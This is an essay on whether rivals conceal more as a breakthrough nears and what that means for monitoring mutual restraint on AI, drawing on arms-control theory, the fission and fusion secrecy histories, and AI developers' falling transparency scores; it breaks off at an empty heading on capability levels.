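# Secrecy near technological breakthroughs and the monitoring of mutual restraint

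## The claim about secrecy and what it depends on

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which two or more rivals each hold back a technology on condition that the others do the same, whether under a treaty or a tacit understanding. Suppose that two powers, A and B, both fear a certain technology and have paused work on it. B's scientists keep publishing on related questions that the pause allows, and A's analysts read their papers. Then, within a few months, the papers stop. B may have restarted the forbidden work. Or it may still be keeping to the pause, but have told its scientists to stop publishing because it concluded that their papers were helping terrorists or A's companies. A can't tell which from the lack of papers, and has to choose whether to ask B, wait, or restart its own programme.

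One claim about mutual restraint is that rivals hide more as a breakthrough approaches, so each side knows less about what the other is doing just when cheating would bring the greatest advantage. Restraint can then end because one side wrongly believes that the other has already broken it.

### Monitoring, errors and temptation

Monitoring is everything A does to learn whether B is keeping to the pause. It includes satellites, intercepted signals, spies and the reading of journals, as well as inspections if B permits them. In practice monitoring is nearly always imperfect, meaning that its signals are only statistically related to what B did. A false alarm is a signal that points to a violation when there was none, and a missed violation is one that produces no alarm. With the same instruments, A can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, if A treats every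 silent laboratory as a breach, it will miss few violations but often accuse B wrongly, whereas if it waits for a photograph of the finished machine, it will rarely accuse B wrongly but will usually detect violations late.

A has a false suspicion when it believes that B is cheating but B is complying. False alarms, which are mistaken signals of cheating, can produce this belief more easily than it may seem. Suppose, for illustration, that B cheats in one year out of twenty, and that A's analysts raise an alarm in nine out of ten years in which B cheats and in one out of ten years in which B complies. Over a thousand years, they would raise 45 correct alarms in the 50 years when B cheats and 95 false ones in the 950 years when B complies. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, would be correct. If A retaliated at every alarm, it would usually be punishing a rival that had kept its word,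 even though its analysts are right nine times out of ten. A can also form a false suspicion without an alarm, just because it thinks that anyone in B's place would cheat.

Temptation is what a party gains immediately by cheating while its rival still complies. It is largest where the parties expect a decisive capability, which its first holder could turn into a lasting advantage. Experts dispute whether AI offers such a capability, but a party's temptation depends on what that party believes. The response window also matters. It is the time between the start of a secret violation and the point after which answering it no longer helps. If B needs 24 months to finish in secret and A needs 10 months to mount an answer, the window is 14 months, and evidence that reaches A in month 18 comes too late, even if it is accurate.

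None of this requires the parties to trust each other. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe two forms that restraint in AI could take. One is an internationally coordinated halt, with controls on specialised chips. The other is "Threat of Sabotage", in which states keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. Barnett and Scher expect even this hostile version to stay stable only if states can monitor each other's projects well.

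### Some background on AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running a learning procedure on a great deal of data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Training frontier models, the most capable ones, takes many thousands of advanced chips, which developers keep in data centres, large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

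A developer can use a finished model inside the company before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the typical gap between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced at roughly three to nine months. This figure is the author's guess.

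Developers also use their models for AI research, for instance to write the code for the next model. If models did this research without people, each building a better successor, the process would be recursive self-improvement. This matters to restraint because a secret lead could then grow in private, and the response window could shrink before anyone outside knew it had opened.

### The four steps

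Stated in full, the claim is a chain:

1. A breakthrough seems near to at least one of the parties.
2. Because it seems near, the parties conceal more than they did before.
3. Because they conceal more, the signals that each side reads about the other get worse, with more false alarms, more missed violations or both.
4. Because the signals are worse while temptation is high, restraint breaks, perhaps on a false suspicion.

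Each step can fail while the others hold. They also multiply. If someone gave each step a 70% chance, supposing the steps before it to be true, the whole chain would come out at about 24%. So a person can find every link plausible and still think the complete story unlikely. (Restraint could of course end in other ways, and its overall chance of ending could be much higher than that.)

The chain begins with a belief about the technology. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect about the technology, whatever its actual state. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A government that thinks AGI is a year away may act on that belief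 even if the engineers are stuck. A breakthrough may also arrive with so little warning that nobody has time to start hiding anything, in which case the later steps in the chain don't happen.

A laboratory is evidence that secrecy rises near a breakthrough only if it becomes more secretive because a breakthrough is near. One that has always kept its designs to itself does not count, nor does one that becomes secretive for an unrelated reason. The reasons are hard to judge from outside. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company presents this as security, and the risk of theft is reason enough for it. But anyone running a covert project, meaning a development programme hidden from the other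 parties to mutual restraint, would want the same clusters.

Concealment also has to work against the rival government. The AI Futures post notes that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The post predicts something similar in AI, with the Chinese government well informed about American projects that the American public has never heard of. If that is right, secrecy could increase a great deal without much changing what the rival knows. A rival can also lose visibility when nobody is hiding anything. Barnett and Scher think that visibility into AI projects is probably high now because frontier training needs so many chips, and they warn that this could change. A method that needed far fewer chips would leave less for a rival to notice, even if its inventors were open about their work.

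Restraint can survive poor signals if the response window is long enough for a party in doubt to wait, and it can collapse despite perfect signals if one side announces that it is leaving. The chapters in Kreps and Brundage's collection disagree about where the danger comes from. Sarah Kreps sees it in a long ambiguous period before AGI, when states misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage sees it in the speed of the competition, which rewards cutting corners on safety and security, so things can go badly wrong even among rivals who see each other clearly. The collection's editors think the disagreement depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely, which is close to asking whether the second step of the chain is true.

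### What a party can hide

"Secrecy" covers at least four things, and a rival loses something different with each.

| What a party hides | Examples in AI | What its rival loses |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Training algorithms, model designs | The means to copy the work |
| Capability levels | How well the best internal model writes code, does research or breaks into computers | A sense of how near a decisive capability is |
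| Inputs | Numbers of chips, electricity supply, research staff | An estimate of how large a programme the party could be running |
| Compliance | Whether a forbidden training run is under way | The answer on which restraint depends |

Hidden methods are the least troubling for mutual restraint, and may even help it. If B publishes a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, everyone, including states outside the agreement, is closer to having one. Guarding the weights also helps, because it stops others from taking the model and need not hide what the model can do. But Barnett and Scher raise a difficulty for the sabotage form of restraint. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress, and it is not obvious that any such level exists.

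If A knows that B's best model is mediocre, it has time to investigate an odd signal, but if A has no idea how capable B's models are, it may feel it has to act now. A usually lacks this knowledge because models are deployed internally. This need not involve any intent to deceive, since a company may just not have finished testing. A party might also want to show its capabilities while hiding its methods, to impress investors or deter an enemy. So evidence that laboratories publish fewer algorithms does not by itself show that they reveal less about what their models can do.

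Inputs are mostly physical, which makes them harder to hide, but a state can use inputs located in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A rival that counted only data centres inside China would miss the overseas ones.

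The other three are evidence about compliance, but someone could know a good deal about them and still not know whether B is complying. For example, the same chips can serve paying customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, make the related point that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so checking on one means looking into the other. Conversely, an inspector might in principle confirm that no forbidden run is taking place without learning anything about B's algorithms.

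Compliance also depends on what the parties promised. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continues inside the company. This would fully comply with a promise of "no large training run", but may well not comply with a promise of "no progress". To check the second promise, a rival who could count every chip and researcher at the company would still have to find out what they were working on.

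### Commitments in December 2026

Restraint in AI became a practical political issue in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Within a day, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). It remained unclear how much one country could slow down alone. Amodei's second essay called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for a slower pace, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require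 an agreement with China.

No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. None of the main public commitments, whether between the United States and China or among AI companies, is a verified limit on development. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November US officials announced an understanding with China that people must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, which restricts use, not development. President Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they would contain or when they would come (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).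 The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include an external auditor by 31 December and a board review by 31 January 2027, but no ceiling on what the companies may train. Anthropic's delay holds back a training run, but it binds only one company, and Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, 2026).

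## Why states and developers hide more as a decisive capability nears

Parties that comply with a pause may have reasons to hide, as cheaters do, depending on what else they have to protect. Those reasons may grow as the technology gets closer. If they do, each party will see the other become more secretive near a breakthrough, even when the other is complying.

### Motives for hiding

The simplest motive is to keep useful knowledge from a rival. A hint about methods does little for a rival who is ten years behind on everything else, but it could save months for one who lacks only a single step. Publishing the same paper therefore hurts the publisher more as both sides get closer. The motive is strongest where a rival can cancel an advantage just by learning of it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviets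 could have responded by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the ability, and Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that the United States took years to recover even part of it. A party that complies with a pause also has reason to hide what it learned beforehand, because it can't be sure that its rival has stopped.

Parties may also hide to avoid an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would see any project to build it as a threat to their existence and might rationally sabotage or bomb it. They would have to act before the project finished, because afterwards its owner would already have the advantage. The danger to the project therefore increases as it nears completion,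 and so does the value of hiding its progress. A complying party has less to fear because it isn't building superintelligence, but a rival could still attack it on a false suspicion or want to destroy its data centres in a crisis.

Some project leaders fear opposition at home more than any foreign country. In a post for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to worry about a public backlash and about domestic opponents who could slow or stop the project. That worry grows as the project's results become more alarming. It also separates cheats from honest parties better than the other motives do, because an organisation that has already stopped its work has little left for a legislature to shut down. But a company that works right up to a permitted limit may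 hide how close it has come, in case lawmakers lower the limit.

Fear of theft is reason enough for restricted clusters like Anthropic's, and it grows as models improve because better models are more worth stealing. This motive for secrecy remains during a pause. If a state or developer pauses with a dangerous model already on its machines, guarding that model is part of keeping the pause, because a thief would not be bound by the agreement.

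A party may also want to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists or from states outside the agreement. The closer the research comes to a working weapon, the less work an outsider would need to do to finish it. An honest party may worry about this more than a cheat does, since it may have agreed to pause because it fears the technology.

So innocent and guilty parties may behave alike, and they probably become harder to tell apart near a breakthrough, because most innocent motives for secrecy grow at the same time as the guilty ones.

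### What inspections give away

An honest party, unlike a cheat, wants A to know the truth, and it could invite A's inspectors in. States seldom do this, even though a verified limit would save both sides the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspector who can see whether a state is complying can usually also see things that would help an enemy.

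In their model, B can try to arm in secret while A watches. Each attempt costs B something and has some chance of succeeding in a given period. If it succeeds, everybody learns of it at once. If it fails, A may or may not notice that B tried, and A is more likely to notice if B has admitted inspectors. B will keep to a deal only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

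*chance that the attempt comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of the attempt*

The value of the deal is what the two sides save by having it, and the gain from success is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished B.

As a breakthrough gets closer, a fairly small step towards the weapon can greatly increase the transparency that the deal needs, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the deal is worth 10, success brings a gain of 60, and making an attempt reduces the payoff by 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the right-hand side is 5, so at least half of all attempts must become known. A tenth of them succeed and reveal themselves, so A must detect about 44% of the failures. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the right-hand side becomes 8, and A must detect about 76% of the failures.

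Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their opposing security requirement is that what the inspectors learn must not help A so much that A would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If A needs more openness than B can safely give, no deal is possible.

The temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out a deal. If openness did not weaken B militarily, B could admit as many inspectors as A wanted, and the two could agree even if B could acquire a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. In this model, a nearby breakthrough is a problem only for parties that have other secrets to protect.

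By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, who could also have exposed secrets about Saddam Hussein's security. He lived in palaces big enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

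A state can also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

In the model, A can miss a violation but never receives a signal of one that did not happen. The model therefore explains why states fail to reach agreements better than why false suspicion might cause an agreement to collapse. Explaining such a collapse requires looking at the Iraqi case. Coe and Vaynman also tested the theory on cases they chose themselves, although the arms races in those cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

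### Dual use and integration

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is integration, or how many other things the technology is part of. The more integrated it is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will come across. Vaynman and Volpe compared these classifications with the record of arms control.

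| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970. The technology itself put few obstacles in the way of agreements. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Agreements relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material. Agreements needed intrusive inspections, which states could tolerate. | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970. Agreements almost never emerged. |

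Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Of the five technologies there, only biotechnology is covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The top left-hand corner holds only two technologies, so there is little evidence that it is favourable.

Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In 1966 American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult for the Soviets to hide bombs in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to wreck it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. When the superpowers tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon,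 but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for such a ban could disclose too much about American space systems.

Nuclear power was different, even though a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But inspectors could learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from a nuclear plant, and the officials recognised that Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

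Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it is military or civilian, and states would refuse because the same algorithms run so much else. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for an ordinary weapon, but with a decisive capability it would probably be too late to respond.

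Their theory also offers a competing explanation for rising secrecy, one that doesn't depend on how near a breakthrough is. States found satellite inspections harder to accept as satellites became more useful. AI is spreading through armies and businesses while it improves, so states might become less willing to open it to inspection even if nobody expected a decisive capability soon.

Katzke and Futerman take the opposite view of superintelligence, claiming that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and so would be a good candidate for verification. The disagreement arises partly because Vaynman and Volpe are discussing limits on military AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman are discussing limits on one enormous project. The project's size would help an inspector find it. But developers now train their most capable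 models to sell them, so a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business until quite late. On this point, Vaynman and Volpe's account seems closer to how the industry works.

### Fewer people to keep the secret

A large project is hard to hide because many people know about it. Google's work on Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, became public in 2018. Kokotajlo argues that an AGI project would need fewer people, since the AI itself could do much of the research. He expects only a few teams in a closed-off part of the company, plus its leaders and security staff, to know what the latest systems can do. A few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether those systems were safe. He also expects some White House officials to know, because a president who first learned of the project from a leak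 might shut it down, whereas one who was already involved would be angry with the leaker.

His guess of a three-to-nine-month delay before announcement dates from about 2025. He kept the post in draft for a year and published it after his group released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He predicts that leaders will try to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to build something better.

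Kokotajlo no longer thinks it would be wise to keep milestones secret. He used to believe that announcing one would make rivals race harder, but now believes they will race about as hard as they can regardless. Under mutual restraint, rivals are not racing as hard as they can, and news of a milestone could make them start. The fear of spurring on a rival may therefore be a better reason for secrecy during a pause than during a race.

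He says his prediction could fail if the training itself is hard to conceal, for example because a model has to learn from millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible anyway, given the resources a project would need. The two views are partly compatible, because a rival can know that a project exists, and roughly how many chips it has, without knowing what its best model can do.

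### Motives for revealing

States often reveal their military capabilities, because a secret weapon can't deter rivals or reassure allies. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that scholars have underestimated the benefits of revealing, especially in long peacetime rivalries, where a state may gain more from impressing others now than from surprising an enemy in a war that may never come. They expect a state to conceal a capability that is unique and that its rival could counter, and to reveal one that it could replace or that its rival would be slow to counter. *Conceal or Reveal* tests this prediction on one long case, American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and finds that it holds.

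Two examples from their earlier article show the contrast. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme to disrupt Soviet command systems and kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept these messages was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly.

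A state can also reveal what it can do while concealing how. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long, Holmes (2020) gives the example of a navy that lets others know it can hit ships from a certain distance but withholds the technical data. He adds that forces may use a weapon badly if too much secrecy keeps them from practising with it under realistic conditions.

Disclosure isn't always informative. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a system so that its rivals spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. American officials apparently did something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when they let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false details about how it worked. Someone counting announcements would have recorded an increase in openness, even though the Soviets may have ended up understanding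 the engineering less well.

Green and Long did not write about races for a decisive capability, but their two conditions suggest how secrecy might change during one. Just before the breakthrough, the leader's advantage is unique and the rival can still respond by stealing, striking or speeding up, so the leader should conceal its progress. Once the leader has the weapon, the rival can no longer prevent that, so the leader has more reason to show it. The American government behaved roughly like this with the atomic bomb. It hid the project for years, then published an official history of how it had made the weapon within days of bombing Nagasaki in August 1945, though it withheld many technical details.

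Companies have commercial reasons to reveal what their models can do. A developer that needs billions of dollars for its next data centre has to convince investors that the last one was worth it. Customers want to know what a model can do before they pay for it, and many good researchers want to publish. It is unclear how these motives change near a breakthrough. If AI takes over much of the research, a company will have less need to attract researchers, but it may depend more on investors because it will want even more chips. However, it could show those investors its results in private.

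### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

Nuclear fission is the best-documented case of scientists going silent before a breakthrough. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in 1934, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In such a reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Around the turn of 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, but they did not yet know whether the splitting released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going.

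On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium did emit neutrons and a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard wanted secrecy only if the experiments showed that a bomb might be within reach.

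In March he met Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller to decide whether to publish the Americans' own results. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority. Within a day or two they learned that Joliot's group had already published. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of 1945, Smyth describes a wider attempt that spring. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had printed a letter on the subject. The letter's author had sent it in before all the Americans had joined the agreement, so if that was Joliot's reason, voluntary restraint among friendly scientists failed even though the author had broken no promise.

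Physicists then published freely for about another year. A review article in January 1940 cited nearly a hundred papers on fission, all from the twelve months since its discovery. But some authors had begun to hesitate. On 6 February Szilard (1940) sent the *Physical Review* a paper and asked its editor to hold it until someone had consulted Washington, since the government had shown an interest for reasons of national defence. In April Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. Smyth says Breit's main concern was uranium fission. By mid-1940 the physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete. When chemists in California discovered plutonium that December, they sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details did not appear until after the war.

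The 1940 halt worked where the 1939 one had failed, but several things had changed. A bomb seemed more plausible, which fits the claim that proximity increases secrecy. Europe was also at war, and a committee that dealt with the journals had replaced personal promises. The war alone would have produced a good deal of secrecy. TIME reported during those years that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all the country's scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little new research it could print.

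Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist and co-discoverer of spontaneous fission, noticed the silence in 1942. While serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for work on his subject and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

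Flerov drew the same conclusion from the silence of the Americans and the British as from that of the Germans. He was right about the Americans and the British but only partly right about Germany, which had a uranium project but decided during 1942 against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. His letter wasn't Moscow's only evidence. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. It is therefore uncertain how much the missing papers contributed to the Soviet decision, although withholding them did not keep a capable outsider from noticing the subject.

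Secrecy eased somewhat once the bomb existed. In a statement of 4 February 1946, Robert Oppenheimer, Harold Urey and other signatories asked for the release of research withheld during the war. According to APS News (2024), they said that the army itself wished to release information that would not endanger national security.

### Controlled fusion, 1951–1958

Research on controlled fusion, by contrast, moved from secrecy to openness. Its goal is to join light atoms in a reactor, where they release energy steadily, instead of in a bomb. Governments hoped for cheap electricity but knew that the neutrons from such a reactor could also make material for nuclear weapons.

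A false claim helped to start the American fusion programme. In March 1951 President Perón of Argentina announced that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The news prompted Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, to think about how it might be done, and within months the American government was paying for his secret project. Britain and the Soviet Union also had secret programmes. Over the next few years all three countries found that the hot gas was far harder to confine than they had hoped.

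Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, made the first dramatic disclosure in April 1956, when he lectured on Soviet fusion experiments at the British laboratory at Harwell. The British scientists in the audience were not allowed to describe their own experiments. The Americans and the British had lifted most of their secrecy by September 1958, when the three countries showed one another their fusion machines at a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva.

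Secrecy around fusion research ended only partly because success had turned out to be distant. The difficulties made a quick military payoff look unlikely and gave each side a reason to want the others' results. But researchers had not become steadily more pessimistic. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA had probably produced fusion, a claim they withdrew a few months later, so Britain was opening up while it thought it was winning. Prestige was part of the reason, as it had been for Kurchatov, whose lecture had also reduced what Britain and the United States could still protect. Fusion is consistent with the idea that states relax secrecy when a capability looks distant, but it is weaker evidence for that than Szilard's letter is for the idea that secrecy tightens as a capability gets close.

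### What the two cases can show

The atomic bomb is the most obvious example of secrecy near a breakthrough, so it can't show how often such secrecy occurs. It does show that the motive is real, because the people involved recorded their reasons at the time, and Szilard made his request depend on the outcome of an experiment. Fusion shows that secrecy can be reversed, even between hostile states. Neither case shows how secrecy affects an agreement between rival governments to hold back a technology, because no such agreement was in force.

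The Soviet Union was open about its plans for the first satellite almost until the launch. In July 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and within days a Soviet scientist said his country would too. In August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, a weapon that many Americans feared would change the balance of power. A Soviet radio magazine had already told amateurs which frequencies to listen to for the satellite's signals. A version of the same rocket launched Sputnik on 4 October. The launch still astonished the American public, which had paid little attention to the announcements.

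The Soviets hid the rocket's design and even the name of its chief designer, Sergei Korolev. But they revealed what they could do, and roughly when, at the stage when they should have been silent if states hide more as a decisive capability nears. Green and Long's two conditions can explain this. The Americans were building similar missiles, so the capability was not unique, and they had no quick way to counter the Soviet one. An AI developer whose rival could still copy its model or attack its data centres would have much less reason to announce its progress.

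## Whether AI developers and governments are disclosing less

AI developers publish less about how they build their models than they did six years ago. But during 2026 the largest American developers published a good deal about what their unreleased models can do and about accidents that embarrassed them. Governments have left much less on record.

### Methods

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its number of layers and the mixture of text used in training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave none of these details, and the company cited competition and safety as its reasons. ChatGPT had come out less than four months earlier, and OpenAI and Google had begun to compete for the same customers, so commercial rivalry is enough to explain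 the change.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made research harder to publish. The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper today, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

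DeepMind also reportedly held back results in which Google's own models did badly, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Hiding a poor result may protect a company's sales, but it doesn't keep a dangerous method from anyone. According to a summary by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new rules saved researchers wasted effort. The scientists who described the rules didn't say how many papers those rules had stopped.

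Many AI companies have never published much research. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, examined 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, and counted the papers on which a company's researcher was the first or corresponding author. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half the companies had none. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more. The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. It also treats 1998 to 2025 as a single period, so it can't show a trend.

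Researchers quoted in the same article gave a commercial explanation. A drug company can patent a finding and then publish it safely, but an AI company gains little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid Google for them.

In 2026 researchers at Stanford found that the most advanced models had become the least transparent, and that companies disclosed little about how they trained them (Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026)). Outsiders now rely partly on rumour when they argue about training methods. In September The Information reported that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that improved its performance but may have made its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI disputed this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

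### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running attempt to measure openness comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities. They ask 100 questions about each developer and its flagship model, and give a point for each one the company answers adequately in its disclosures. The questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing, as well as the model itself, its risks, and how people use it afterwards. The researchers planned from the start to revise the questions as the industry changed (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

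| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Questions | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Public sources, searched by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New set of 100 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers compiled the other six |

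The 2024 rise reflected a real increase in public information, but much of it happened because the researchers asked. They contacted 19 developers, and 14 sent reports (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024)). On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their flagship models.

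The 2025 fall is harder to interpret. The researchers made several questions stricter, and Stanford University (2025) asks readers to keep this in mind when comparing the years. The set of companies also changed, and the four new ones all scored poorly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the 17-point fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, and Anthropic and Mistral, which had done so in 2024, did not in 2025.

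Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

The leading laboratories' scores did not fall furthest, as would be expected if nearness to a breakthrough had driven the decline. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37, though neither Meta nor Mistral was leading the field in 2025. Midjourney, which shares the lowest score, is best known for generating images, which hardly anyone expects to produce a decisive capability. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much each company cares about it, not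 industry-wide pressure.

A rival government would care about the nine questions on computing and the handful on the model's design and capabilities, but probably not about many of the others, such as those on water use or terms of service. The December 2025 scores also cover older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they can't show what happened in 2026.

### Capability levels

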